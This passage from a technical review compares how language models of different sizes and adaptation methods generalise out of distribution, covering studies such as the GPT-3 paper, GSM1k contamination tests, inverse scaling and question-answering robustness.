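Earlier studies had concluded that in-context learning generalises better than fine-tuning, but most of them had compared a prompted GPT-3 with much smaller fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa-large. To separate the effect of the adaptation method from that of model size, researchers need to apply both methods to the same models. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) did this with seven OPT models, which are openly released decoders with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and the same pretraining data.

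In the main experiment, both methods used 16 examples and "Yes" or "No" answers. The researchers repeated each condition with ten different samples of examples. They then tested the models adapted on MNLI or RTE on the part of HANS that detects reliance on shared words.

At 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 12 points with examples from RTE and by 9 points with examples from MNLI. At 13 billion, it led by 11 and 8 points. At 30 billion, the two methods were about equal, with prompting 2 points ahead on the RTE examples. Among the smaller models, the differences were at most 3 points, and both methods did poorly.

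The same results show how comparing methods on models of different sizes can mislead. After RTE, prompting was just 2 points better than fine-tuning when both models had 30 billion parameters, but the prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher than the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model. A researcher who saw only the second comparison might credit the gap to prompting. GLUE-X also compares a large prompted model with small fine-tuned ones, but its small models had far more labelled data, and the large model lost its advantage.

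More labelled data did not always help small models, however. When Mosbach and colleagues raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 128, the smallest models improved on ID data but stayed poor on HANS, while the larger ones improved on both. HANS is designed so that a specific shortcut gives wrong answers, and small models seem to learn that shortcut from the extra data. Most of the GLUE-X test sets are not designed this way, so performance on them depends more on how well a model has learned the task.

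Only the largest fine-tuned models did well on HANS when the researchers chose checkpoints by ID accuracy, but some smaller ones also did well when they chose by accuracy on HANS itself. In the paraphrase experiment, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better on QQP's own data than always guessing the more common label, so that experiment provides little evidence about either method.

### Eight sizes with one recipe

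*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the original GPT-3 paper, has a much better test of size than the GLUE-X appendix. It compares eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All eight had the same basic architecture and trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. Only settings that normally change with size, such as the learning rate, differed. Computation still rose with size, because a larger model performs more operations per token.

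The researchers prompted all eight models without fine-tuning them. They designed some tasks so that the exact items were unlikely to occur in the training text. These included adding or multiplying random numbers, and recovering a word whose letters had been rotated, reversed or separated by random symbols. A search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The web contains plenty of other arithmetic, though, so these tasks are OOD only in the loose sense that the particular problems are new.

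The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the eight model sizes. The prompts contained 50 examples for arithmetic and ANLI and 100 for the word tasks. ANLI is an inference dataset in three rounds, with items selected because models got them wrong. Random guessing scores about 33% on it.

| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
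| Two-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 0.1 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Rotated letters | 4.6 | 14.5 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| Reversed words | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 35.7 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 40.2 |

Increasing model size greatly improved performance on arithmetic and removing symbols, but made almost no difference to reversing words. On ANLI, a 1,400-fold increase in parameters raised scores by about 5 points in the first and third rounds, but in the second round the largest model scored lower than the smallest. On WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest model scored 49.4%. That is no better than guessing between the two possible answers, even after the researchers tried several ways of phrasing the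 question.

Many of the gains appear only in the larger models. On two-digit addition, the models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters scored 2.0%, 4.1% and 3.5%. The nineteen fine-tuned models in GLUE-X span roughly the same range of sizes, and an experimenter who tested only these sizes would conclude that size has no effect on addition. Accuracy can also start to rise at different sizes for different tasks, so a flat result over one range is little help in predicting results over the next.

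Larger models also make better use of the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, adding worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format cut the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. The effect of size therefore depends on the method of adaptation, and a comparison that uses only one method cannot separate the effects of the two.

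Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as WiC, paraphrase and inference. Its low scores on MNLI and QQP in GLUE-X fit that pattern, although its scores on RTE and STS-B are respectable. Their paper also reported an earlier near-tie, similar to the one in GLUE-X, on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. The prompted 175-billion-parameter model averaged 71.8 and a fine-tuned BERT-large averaged 69.0. Again, the two models had similar averages but very different abilities, with GPT-3 21 points ahead on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and 20 points behind on WiC.

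### One study cited for opposite conclusions

Brown and colleagues cited a study by Hendrycks and others when explaining why they avoided fine-tuning, as observing that larger models do not necessarily generalise better out of distribution. A year later, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) cited the same study as finding that larger models consistently improve out-of-distribution performance.

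In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa models, trained several older kinds of network for comparison, and tested them on distribution shifts within seven datasets or pairs of datasets. They found that larger BERT and ALBERT models did not reduce the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

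The detailed results allow ten comparisons between BERT-base and BERT-large, excluding the restaurant reviews, where all the shifts are mild. BERT-large has the higher OOD score in eight of them, but it also has the larger drop in six. For example, when models trained on news questions from CNN were tested on questions from the Daily Mail, BERT-base fell 6.5 points, from 53.2 to 46.7, and BERT-large fell 7.4 points, from 67.2 to 59.8, which still left it 13 points ahead.

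The two citations rely on different measures. Brown and colleagues report the study's conclusion about the gap, while Zhong and colleagues refer to the scores. Zhong and colleagues are roughly right, but "consistently" is too strong. When models trained to judge the similarity of news headlines were tested on another set of news sentences, BERT-base scored 69.9 and BERT-large 63.6. On the restaurant reviews, BERT-large scored higher in seven comparisons and lower in five.

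Hendrycks and colleagues also found that RoBERTa-large was more robust than BERT-large, and credited its larger pretraining dataset. It scored 75.5 on the headline task, almost 12 points more than BERT-large, though the two models' layers have the same shape. The study's older models also offer a small test of architecture. A recurrent network and a convolutional network (which processes text through short sliding windows) started from the same word2vec word vectors and trained on long film reviews, where they scored 89.9 and 91.0. On short reviews, the recurrent network fell to 63.7 and the convolutional one only to 83.0. Switching only the word vectors to GloVe removed this apparent 19-point advantage, with the two networks scoring 79.9 and 80.0.

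An experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives another reason why a larger model can lose on a particular test set. They pretrained BERT in five sizes with ten random seeds each, then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times per task. The largest size was more accurate overall than the smallest by 2 to 10 points, depending on the task. Yet it was worse on at least 1% to 4% of test items, even after allowing for random variation between runs. Some of these items had wrong or debatable labels, but many were correctly labelled. All the items were in-distribution, so the result does not directly measure out-of-distribution generalisation, but a test set with an unusually large share of items on which the larger model does worse could favour the smaller one.

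### Size within one recent family

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3 on a shift that changes how text is split into tokens but not the text itself. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way. For instance, "time" might always be a single token, even though the vocabulary also contains "ti" and "me". A model trained only on the standard splits has rarely processed the alternatives. Ghosh and Jyothi chose alternative splits at random and measured how much accuracy fell in 27 languages.

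This shift avoids a common problem with the relative drop, because the questions are word for word the same and a lower score cannot come from harder ones. The alternative cuts make the input longer, but most of the drop remained in a separate check with inputs of almost equal length.

The table shows the relative drop, in per cent, on two short-answer tasks and two multiple-choice tasks. It leaves out the smallest model's multiple-choice results, which are unreliable because that model often failed to follow the instructions.

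| Task | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 21.1 | 19.9 | 16.2 | 27.5 | 7.9 |
| MLQA (questions about a passage) | 14.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 24.4 | 14.7 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (general knowledge) | – | 9.0 | 7.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
| Multi-ARC (school science) | – | 8.5 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 9.9 |

Within Qwen3, larger models' scores dropped less under distribution shift on every task. On MGSM, the ordinary score stayed between 44 and 46 across model sizes, so better mathematics does not explain the smaller drop there. Hendrycks and colleagues found otherwise for BERT, but they studied a different kind of shift and far smaller models.

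The differences between families are bigger. At 8 billion parameters, Llama's drop on MLQA is twice Qwen3's, or 12.4 points larger, while going from 4 to 14 billion parameters within Qwen3 reduces the drop by 3.8 points. But all these models are decoder-only transformers, so, as in GLUE-X, a difference between families is not necessarily one of architecture. The families also differ in training text, later training and, most relevantly here, the tokenizer. Ghosh and Jyothi state that they did not isolate the causes.

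They did test one change at a fixed size and architecture, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on about 1,100 English science questions, with thirty copies of each, most of them with randomly chosen cuts. Averaged over all the languages, its Multi-ARC accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the standard cuts and from 71.8% to 74.8% with the random ones. Moving to the 14-billion-parameter model without this fine-tuning would have gained only about 1 point on the random cuts. The relative drop from standard to random cuts was 8.6% after fine-tuning, almost the same as before, because both scores had risen by similar amounts.

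## Do the largest models overfit to benchmarks? The GSM1k test

Very large models may have mixed results on shifted data because they overfit to benchmarks. Researchers tested this explanation in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of newly written arithmetic problems that match an older public set. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems than on the older ones, but the strongest models did not, and within a family the gap usually shrank as models got larger. This is good evidence against the explanation for one benchmark, but it doesn't settle the matter because people use "overfitting" for at least three different things.

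### Memorising, tuning and learning narrow rules

A model may memorise test items that were in its training text. Larger models can store more rare text, so they might memorise more of these items. To detect memorisation, researchers can check whether a model gives test items a higher probability than equally difficult items written after its training. They can also search the training text for test items and compare the model's scores on those they find with its scores on the rest. Memorised text does not always raise a score, since a model may have stored a passage without the question or the answer.

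Developers may also tune a model to a benchmark by collecting training data that resemble it or releasing the checkpoint that scores best on it. This can cause overfitting even if the training text contains no test items. Developers can do this with models of any size.

Finally, a large model might learn narrower rules than a small one from the same data. Showing this would require a controlled comparison of models of several sizes, tested on cases that are missing from the training data but that a general rule would cover.

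GSM1k measures how much memorisation and tuning together inflate a score. It cannot separate their effects, and it does not test whether larger models learn narrower rules.

### How the new problems match the old ones

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the data company Scale AI paid people to write similar problems. Each writer was given three GSM8K problems and a number of solution steps, and had to write an original problem with that many steps without using a language model. The requested step counts followed the estimated distribution in GSM8K.

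The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded every problem where their answer differed from the intended one, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. Models find large numbers harder, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the sizes of the answers match those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

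Two checks with people suggest that GSM1k closely matches GSM8K. In the first, 19 annotators picked out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In the second, 14 annotators had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. The new problems are probably no harder and may be slightly easier, although 14 people are too few to be sure of a difference that small. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained only on text from before 2021, which scored about the same on both sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because one of the models, the largest GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

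The main evaluation covered 63 models. Its prompt contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and a program took the last number in each response as the answer. The team repeated the evaluation with a second prompt whose examples came from elsewhere. The choice of prompt can greatly affect a single model's results. DeepSeek-Math 7B, for example, scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. Its GSM1k score was 3.1 points higher than its GSM8K score with the first prompt, but 6.4 points lower with the second.

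### The gap by family and size

The largest gap with the main prompt was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. The gap averaged 2.1 points across all 63 models with the main prompt and 1.5 with the second. Zhang and colleagues found signs of overfitting in almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral families, and weaker signs in Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama.

The table uses the full results to compare the smallest and largest versions in each model family. It gives each version's GSM8K score minus its GSM1k score, in points. The Mixtral names give the number and size of the subnetworks in each model, and 4k and 128k are the lengths of text, in tokens, that the Phi-3 versions accept.

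| Models | Sizes | Gap, main prompt | Gap, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Chat | 6B, 34B | 8.0, 3.5 | 5.8, 2.2 |
| Xwin-Math | 7B, 70B | 6.0, 3.4 | 3.3, 0.5 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 5.4, 1.1 | 1.3, −3.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B, 70B | 6.2, 1.4 | 2.3, 0.8 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B, 8x22B | 3.5, 2.0 | 1.3, 0.2 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 8x7B, 8x22B | 3.0, 2.6 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Phi-3 4k | mini, medium | 4.0, 2.0 | 0.7, 1.8 |
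| Phi-3 128k | mini, medium | 1.1, 4.4 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 1.5, 4.3 | 1.6, 3.6 |
| CodeLlama | 7B, 70B | −0.7, 2.4 | 2.7, 3.7 |

In the first eight rows, the smaller model solves more than 40% of GSM8K. The larger model has the smaller gap in seven of these eight comparisons with either prompt, and the exception is a different Phi-3 pair for each prompt. For Gemma and CodeLlama, the larger model has the larger gap. Their smallest versions solve fewer than 20% of the problems, so their scores can't fall by much. As a share of the GSM8K score, the gap is about 8% for both sizes of Gemma.

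Few of these comparisons are conclusive alone, because the gap has a standard error of about 2 points for a model that solves about half the problems. Together, they don't support the idea that the largest models overfit most, and are weak evidence for the opposite.

The frontier models of 2024 scored nearly the same on the old and new problems. With the main prompt, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, GPT-4 scored 91.1% and 92.3%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% and 82.4%. With the second prompt, the one exception was the April version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 3.5 points lower on the new problems, but the May version scored 1.4 points higher on them. The developers do not publish the sizes of these models, so the results are evidence against overfitting in the strongest models but cannot be tied to parameter count.

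Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for why frontier models show no gap. Their developers may take more care to remove test items from the training data, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems even if they have trained on the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because they describe Mistral Large as the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for Mistral to clean the training data of its largest model only.

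If they are right, a gap of zero does not show that a model's training data are free of GSM8K problems, because a model that can solve every one of them unaided gains nothing from having memorised the answers.

Even the overfitted models had learned arithmetic that carried over to new problems. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points but still solved 50.4% of GSM1k. Llama 2 70B, with more than 25 times as many parameters, solved 54.4%.

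Zhang and colleagues queried the commercial models between April and July 2024 and committed to publishing all of GSM1k by June 2025. Later models may therefore have trained on its problems too, which would make the test less informative for them.

### Likelihood as a sign of memorisation

To find out whether memorisation caused the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems. They added up the log-probabilities of the tokens and divided by the number of characters $c$, so that models with different tokenizers would be comparable:

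$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Models that found the test problems more probable tended to have larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.36 ($p = 0.03$). (The abstract labels this figure $r^2$, but the analysis describes it as a rank correlation, which makes the relationship weaker than the abstract implies.)

Several models do not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test problems the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, 7.2 points, but gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that grades individual steps of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma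 models have almost no gap, although their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems and they give the test set a high probability.

Memorisation is therefore probably only part of the cause, and some kind of tuning likely accounts for some of the rest. The measure also has a weakness, because a model that is good at predicting text in general will give GSM8K a high probability even if it has not trained on it. Comparing each model's probability for GSM8K with its probability for GSM1k would largely remove this problem.

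### What GPT-3's developers checked

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for both overfitting and contamination. To measure overfitting, they compared the model's prediction error on its training text with its error on held-out text from the same sources, after removing duplicates between the two. The difference grew only slightly with model size and training time, and even the 175-billion-parameter version did not overfit its training set by a significant amount. This is unsurprising, since training made less than one full pass through most of GPT-3's web text.

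The result does not rule out that a benchmark was contaminated, because it is an average over so much text. A benchmark with 1,000 items of 100 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, about one three-millionth of the 300 billion on which GPT-3 trained. The model could memorise every item without visibly changing the average error. The held-out text also contained no duplicates of training text, whereas some benchmarks did.

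Brown and colleagues tried to remove the benchmarks from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some overlaps in place, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and scored the model on the rest. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but leaving out the flagged items hardly changed the score in most cases.

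Many flagged items were harmless. In three reading-comprehension sets, for example, the training text contained the passages but not the questions and answers. Two other benchmarks looked more suspicious. For PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the score fell by 3 points without the flagged items. But it fell by a similar amount for a model 25 times smaller, which would have been much less able to memorise them, so the flagged items may have been easier. For Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to, the training text contained 132 of the test items in a different format, and the score fell by 2.6%.

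This is fairly good evidence that exact copies did not inflate most of GPT-3's scores. The smaller GPT-3 models showed similar changes. But the items left after filtering may be easier or harder than those removed, and searching for shared runs of words misses paraphrases.

Larger models seem to memorise more of the text around benchmark questions. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compared how well GPT-3 and three sizes of LLaMA predicted benchmark passages, Wikipedia text from their training period, and Wikipedia articles created after their training. All four models predicted the benchmark passages better than the new articles, and the effect was weaker in LLaMA 7B than in the larger models. New articles may be harder to predict because they contain unfamiliar names and events. The test covered only passages, so it does not show that any model knew the answers.

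### Larger models and narrower rules

A separate question is whether large models learn narrower rules from the same data. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It studies a kind of inference that people make readily. Someone who hears that robins have a certain bone will expect sparrows to have it too, but will be much less sure about whales.

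The researchers invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching, so that entities on nearby branches shared more properties. All the names and properties were made-up words. They then continued pretraining existing models for 10,000 steps, mixing sentences about the entities into each of the first 5,000. The sentences never described the tree, so a model could learn the categories only from which entities shared properties.

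The test used a property $P$ that the training text gave to one entity but never to its closest neighbour, $E$. The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to $P$ for $E$ with the probabilities it gave to control properties $C_i$, which belonged to more distant entities:

$$\text{induction advantage} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\left(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i \in C}\log p(C_i \mid f(E))\right)$$

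Here $F$ is a set of sentence templates and $f(E)$ is a template with $E$'s name filled in. A positive value means the model extends a new property to a close relative more readily than to a distant one. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, this advantage disappeared, so it depended on the categories.

The advantage fell as models got larger. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the effect was among the strongest in the smallest model and relatively weak in the larger ones. In OLMo 2, the effect was also stronger at 1 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The larger Pythia models memorised the stated facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store every fact separately, while a small one has to save capacity by representing the categories.

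Since the added data were identical and the models within each family share an architecture, this is evidence that size can reduce generalisation. The evidence is limited because the largest model had 7 billion parameters and there were only eight entities, with each fact repeated at least 5,000 times, which makes memorising unusually easy. It is also debatable whether the larger models were wrong. The test property appeared thousands of times in the training text but never as a property of $E$, so a good predictor of that text should give the combination a low probability.

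Larger models generalised less strongly when the amount of pretraining text was fixed, but training on more ordinary text before the invented facts appeared strengthened generalisation. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so released models may not show the disadvantage of size.

### Large models that lose because of the prompt

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for ordinary benchmark problems on which small models beat large ones. He tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, including GSM8K. Small models (up to 10 billion parameters) did better on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 points. Large models (at least 70 billion) did better on 715.

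Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models and asked for short answers, such as under 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models overtook the small ones on the problems from GSM8K and from MMLU-STEM, a test of scientific knowledge. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the gap stayed almost the same.

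If a different instruction is enough to recover the right answers, the large models failed because of elicitation, meaning how the prompt drew on what they could do, and not because they had learned a narrower rule. Hakim attributes the failures to large models writing too much and introducing errors along the way.

The size of the effect is doubtful, because Hakim selected the problems on which large models had done badly with the original prompt. Some of those failures will have been chance results of the wording, so almost any new prompt would have corrected a few. A fairer test would also have tried a prompt that changed the wording without shortening the answers. The reversals are especially uncertain, because they come from at most 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU-STEM problems. Hakim also acknowledges choosing the large models partly because they tend to overthink, and two of the four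 have only 32 and 67 billion parameters.

An earlier result also suggests that such failures may not persist. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, found eleven. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested these tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, about twice the previous maximum. Accuracy still fell steadily as model size increased on only four tasks. On six others it fell and then rose, and on the last it rose throughout. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four.

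Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and the largest can avoid the distractor and do the intended task. But the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

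Recent models can still fail badly on unfamiliar material. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems in five obscure languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs, for instance, are written with eight symbols, which are commands for moving along a strip of memory and changing its contents. The prompts included the documentation for each language.

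The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any of the obscure languages, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, where instructions lie on a two-dimensional grid. It had up to five attempts per problem and feedback from running the code. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four levels in the obscure languages. Three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average.

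Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to a lack of training data. They counted 684,596 public code repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as the programming language Shakespeare. But these esoteric languages are also difficult by design, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. The scores also do not follow the order of the repository counts. Models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, than in Brainfuck, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125.

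The results show that a perfect score in a common programming language can greatly overstate a model's ability in a rare one. The study did not compare different sizes of the same model, so the results are not evidence that large models generalise worse than small ones.

### Consistency across versions of a question

A model that has learned only a narrow pattern should fail when the details of a question change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many objects are in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Each of the 18 models tested answered every question six times.

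The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lowest, at 18.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right only 70% of the time, but its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

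Developers sell their models in tiers, and the higher tiers were generally more consistent. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna 25.6%. But Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon by 85.8% to 80.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 67.6% to 63.0%. Refusals to answer explain much of the difference between the two Claude models. If large models learned narrower rules, we would expect them to be less consistent. The general trend is the opposite, provided that the higher tiers are also the larger models. However, Kelly and colleagues do not report parameter counts, and the tiers probably differ in training as well.

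The originals and the variants were about equally hard for the twelve best models. This does not rule out benchmark overfitting, because the authors wrote both sets of questions and neither was public. They also kept only questions that at least one of a group of mostly older models got wrong, so the scores do not show how often models fail on everyday questions.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects. Only 8% came from accepting a false premise or answering the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a crucial detail changed. Another language model assigned these labels, so the percentages are approximate. The cheapest models made 111 of the 132 errors in carrying out simple text procedures.

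## Question answering and semantic parsing: the effect of the method of adaptation

The GPT-3 comparison in GLUE-X changed both the model's size and its method of adaptation. Two larger studies from 2022 separate these effects better because each applied several methods of adaptation to models of many sizes. In question answering, effective robustness depended on the method of adaptation but barely on architecture or size. In semantic parsing (translating sentences into formal expressions), the method largely determined whether larger models did better.

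### Fifteen shifted question-answering datasets

Awadalla and colleagues tested more than 350 models, using SQuAD as their ID dataset. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The F1 score measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct one, and humans score about 95. For the OOD tests, they used fifteen other question-answering datasets, drawn from sources including newspaper articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, medical articles, film plots and English exams from China.

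The standard way to adapt a model to SQuAD is to add a span prediction head, a small layer that marks where in the passage the answer begins and ends, and then fine-tune all the weights. The researchers plotted each model's SQuAD score against its average score on the other fifteen datasets, using logit scales, and fitted a trend to the models they had fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. A model's effective robustness is its height above that trend, so fully fine-tuned models average about zero.

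Encoder-only, encoder-decoder and decoder-only models with the same kind of head all fell on one trend, so Awadalla and colleagues concluded that architecture does not affect robustness. But the architectures had different pretraining corpora, and a better corpus could have made up for a worse architecture. In the RoBERTa experiment of Liu, Kumar and colleagues, more pretraining text did not change effective robustness in question answering, which is some evidence against this possibility. However, that experiment covered only one architecture and at most a billion tokens.

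The researchers compared fine-tuned models within the BERT and GPT-2 families to study the effect of model size with the corpus and architecture fixed. Size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness.

This finding means only that size brings no OOD gain beyond what the ID score predicts. Larger models can still score higher on the fifteen datasets, because a larger BERT usually scores higher on SQuAD and the trend predicts a higher OOD score for any model with a higher SQuAD score. The steep baseline from the earlier hypothetical example ($a = 0.8$, $b = -0.4$) maps an ID score of 80 to an OOD score of 67.0, and an ID score of 90 to 79.5. If a small model and a large one had these scores, the large model would be 12.5 points better on the shifted data, but both would have an effective robustness of zero.

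### Prompted models above the trend

Zero-shot and in-context models lay well above the trend, so at the same SQuAD score one would expect a prompted model to do better than a fine-tuned one on the other datasets. But prompted models rarely matched fine-tuned models on SQuAD. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher there than the best in-context model, and the two had similar OOD scores. At least for the best models, fine-tuning therefore greatly improved performance on familiar data without reducing it on shifted data. Prompting made the drop between the two smaller but did not raise the OOD score.

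The prompts may also have made in-context learning look weaker than it is. They contained one or four examples from SQuAD, and the researchers cut the test passage to 200 tokens, which can remove the answer in datasets with long passages.

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned models on small samples of SQuAD, doubling the number of examples from 16 up to 1,024. The GPT models had no span prediction head and instead learned to write out the answer as text, a method called prompt fine-tuning. As the number of examples rose, these models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness. Models with a span prediction head stayed close to the ordinary trend even with only a few examples, so a small number of examples does not make a model robust by itself. The researchers suggest that generating the answer with the model's existing weights preserves some of the robustness it had before fine-tuning.

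Other changes to fine-tuning had no noticeable effect. Parameter-efficient methods, which train a small set of weights and freeze the rest, followed the same trends as full fine-tuning, as did two methods designed to improve robustness.

Size may still matter in combination with adaptation. Among the models prompt-fine-tuned on small samples, the only two with more than a billion parameters, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, were the most robust. The researchers could not tell whether size or architecture was responsible. On SearchQA, which uses questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, most prompted models had no advantage over fine-tuned ones. The exceptions were two large models, GPT-J and OPT 175B.

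The average over fifteen datasets hides other such differences. On new Wikipedia passages, all models scored nearly as well as on SQuAD. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly only once their SQuAD scores had passed about 70. An average is also not necessarily a better guide to robustness than a single dataset. Štefánik and colleagues found that how little models relied on shortcuts agreed more closely with their rankings on TriviaQA alone than with their average rankings on five OOD datasets.

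### Why GLUE-X reached a different verdict

Yang and colleagues concluded that the type of model matters more than its size, while Awadalla and colleagues found that architecture does not affect robustness. Differences in method explain much of this disagreement.

One difference is that GLUE-X measures robustness by relative drop, which can change even when effective robustness does not. In the hypothetical example above, the relative drop is 16.2% for the small model and 11.6% for the large one, although both lie exactly on the trend. A model family that is simply better at a task can therefore look more robust on GLUE-X's measure.

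The studies also group models differently. Awadalla and colleagues compared encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders, while Yang and colleagues compared model families, three of which (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) have nearly the same architecture. When Yang and colleagues used a broader grouping, they found no significant difference in robustness between "generative" models (GPT-2, BART and T5) and "discriminative" ones such as BERT. This is close to the result for question answering, although the generative group mixes decoders with encoder-decoders.

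The relation between ID and OOD scores also varies across GLUE-X's classification tasks. On MRPC, models with higher ID scores tended to have lower OOD scores.

In GLUE-X, T5-base and ELECTRA-base have the same average ID score, 85.92, but T5-base scores 70.05 on the shifted data and ELECTRA-base scores 67.78. Their ID scores cannot explain this 2.3-point gap. The cause could be architecture, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining.

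### Larger models and new combinations

A semantic parser translates a sentence into an expression that a program can execute. In the GeoQuery dataset, for example, the question "what river flows through m0", where m0 stands for a place name, becomes `answer(intersection(river, traverse_2(m0)))`. The expression returns everything that is a river and passes through m0.

A compositional split tests a parser on new or rare combinations of familiar parts. In SMCalFlow-CS, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, the training set has many requests such as "Schedule a meeting with Alex" and questions such as "Who is my manager". The test set contains requests that combine the two, such as "Schedule a meeting with my manager", but only 8, 16 or 32 training examples do so.

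Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether larger models handle such splits better. They fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and two sizes of PaLM, Google's decoder-only model. They also applied prompt tuning to T5, freezing the model's weights and training only 100 vectors placed before the input. Finally, they used in-context learning with PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

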